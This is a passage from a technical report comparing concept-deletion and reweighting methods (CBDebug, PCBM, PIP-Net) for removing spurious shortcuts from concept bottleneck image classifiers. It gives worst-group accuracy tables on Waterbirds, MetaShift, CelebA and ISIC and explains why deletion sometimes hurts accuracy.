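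Because this judge costs almost nothing, Enouen and Galhotra could also include the blond-hair task from CelebA. These are again worst-group accuracies for post-hoc models, in percent:

| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 84.5 ± 2.2 | 8.7 ± 0.9 |
| Deletion only | 2.5 ± 1.1 | 79.6 ± 12.7 | 6.5 ± 9.1 |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 38.0 ± 5.5 | 83.0 ± 2.2 | 22.2 ± 5.9 |
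| Reweighting only | 61.9 ± 15.8 | 84.1 ± 5.2 | 53.3 ± 5.3 |
| Full CBDebug | 58.3 ± 6.0 | 87.5 ± 2.8 | 51.3 ± 3.9 |

On Waterbirds, the language model's choices led to a somewhat higher average than the students' after reweighting, but a much lower one after deletion alone. The language model deleted more concepts, which could explain both differences. Deleting more concepts gives the reweighting step a fuller description of the background, but it also leaves the unretrained label layer with fewer concepts to predict from. The averages come from only three training runs, and Enouen and Galhotra caution that results for post-hoc models depend heavily on chance in training.

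The models that collapsed after deletion seem to have put most images into one class. On CelebA, their average accuracy over all images was 19.9%. Random guessing would get about half right, so the edited models must have labeled most people blond, which is the rarer class. On Waterbirds, average accuracy after deletion was 64.6%, with a standard deviation of 20.7 points. Labeling every bird a landbird would give 78% on that test set and labeling every bird a waterbird would give 22%, so a mixture of such failures would produce a similar spread.

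Higher worst-group accuracy did not always come with a more sensible list of concepts. In the original CelebA model, "male face" counted toward dark hair and "female face" toward blond hair, and both were gone after retraining. But the five highest-weighted concepts for dark hair then included "building", "counter", "ceiling" and "pillar" with ordinary retraining, and "granite", "mirror" and "house" with CBDebug. A judge would still have several concepts to delete from either list. CBDebug also lowered average accuracy on CelebA from 76.2% to 68.7%.

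The fourth dataset, ISIC, contains photographs of skin lesions with distractions such as rulers, hair and ink marks. The metric is the area under the ROC curve, where chance is 50%. The unedited model scored 39.3%. CBDebug scored 58.0%, barely better than chance, with a standard deviation of 11.6 points.

### Why deletion helped in one study and hurt in another

Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the losses in their experiment occurred because a post-hoc model with only 10 to 30 concepts may have ignored useful ones in favor of the dominant shortcut. Deleting the shortcut then leaves the model with little useful information. The two-concept example fits this explanation, since a strong L1 penalty there removed the bird part entirely. PIP-Net uses about 100 to 200 concepts, and deletion alone slightly raised its worst-group accuracy on both datasets. But PIP-Net also differs from the post-hoc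 models in many other ways, including its encoder and the form of its concepts.

Enouen and Galhotra do not compare their result with PCBM's user study, so the remaining explanations are inferences from how the two experiments worked. PCBM's volunteers deleted fewer than four concepts, from one class only, and could not change any weight outside the top ten, whereas the students' deletions applied to every class. After a volunteer removed "cat" from "bus", the model could still use "cat" to recognize cats. CBDebug has no way to mark a concept as spurious for one class and genuine for another. The label layers may also have differed in sparsity. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report a penalty strength of 0.002 for MetaShift, and Enouen and Galhotra used 0.02, which is ten times as strong if both papers use the same scale.

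The strength of the cue probably contributed to the result on Waterbirds, where deleting the background removes the main evidence for either class. In PCBM's scenarios, the companion concept appeared with only one class and was missing from the test images, so deleting it removed less useful evidence. But a dominant cue can't be the whole explanation, because deletion also lowered accuracy by 11 points on cats and dogs, where the unedited model already classified 84.5% of its worst group correctly.

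Rescaling could better explain the results of all three studies. CBDebug's deletion step sets weights to zero without enlarging the others, and its accuracy losses are similar to those in the reproduction. The reproduction used MetaShift, as PCBM's study did, and its participants spent about as long on their choices, yet even greedy deletion lowered accuracy. The dataset and the participants' judgment are therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement by themselves.
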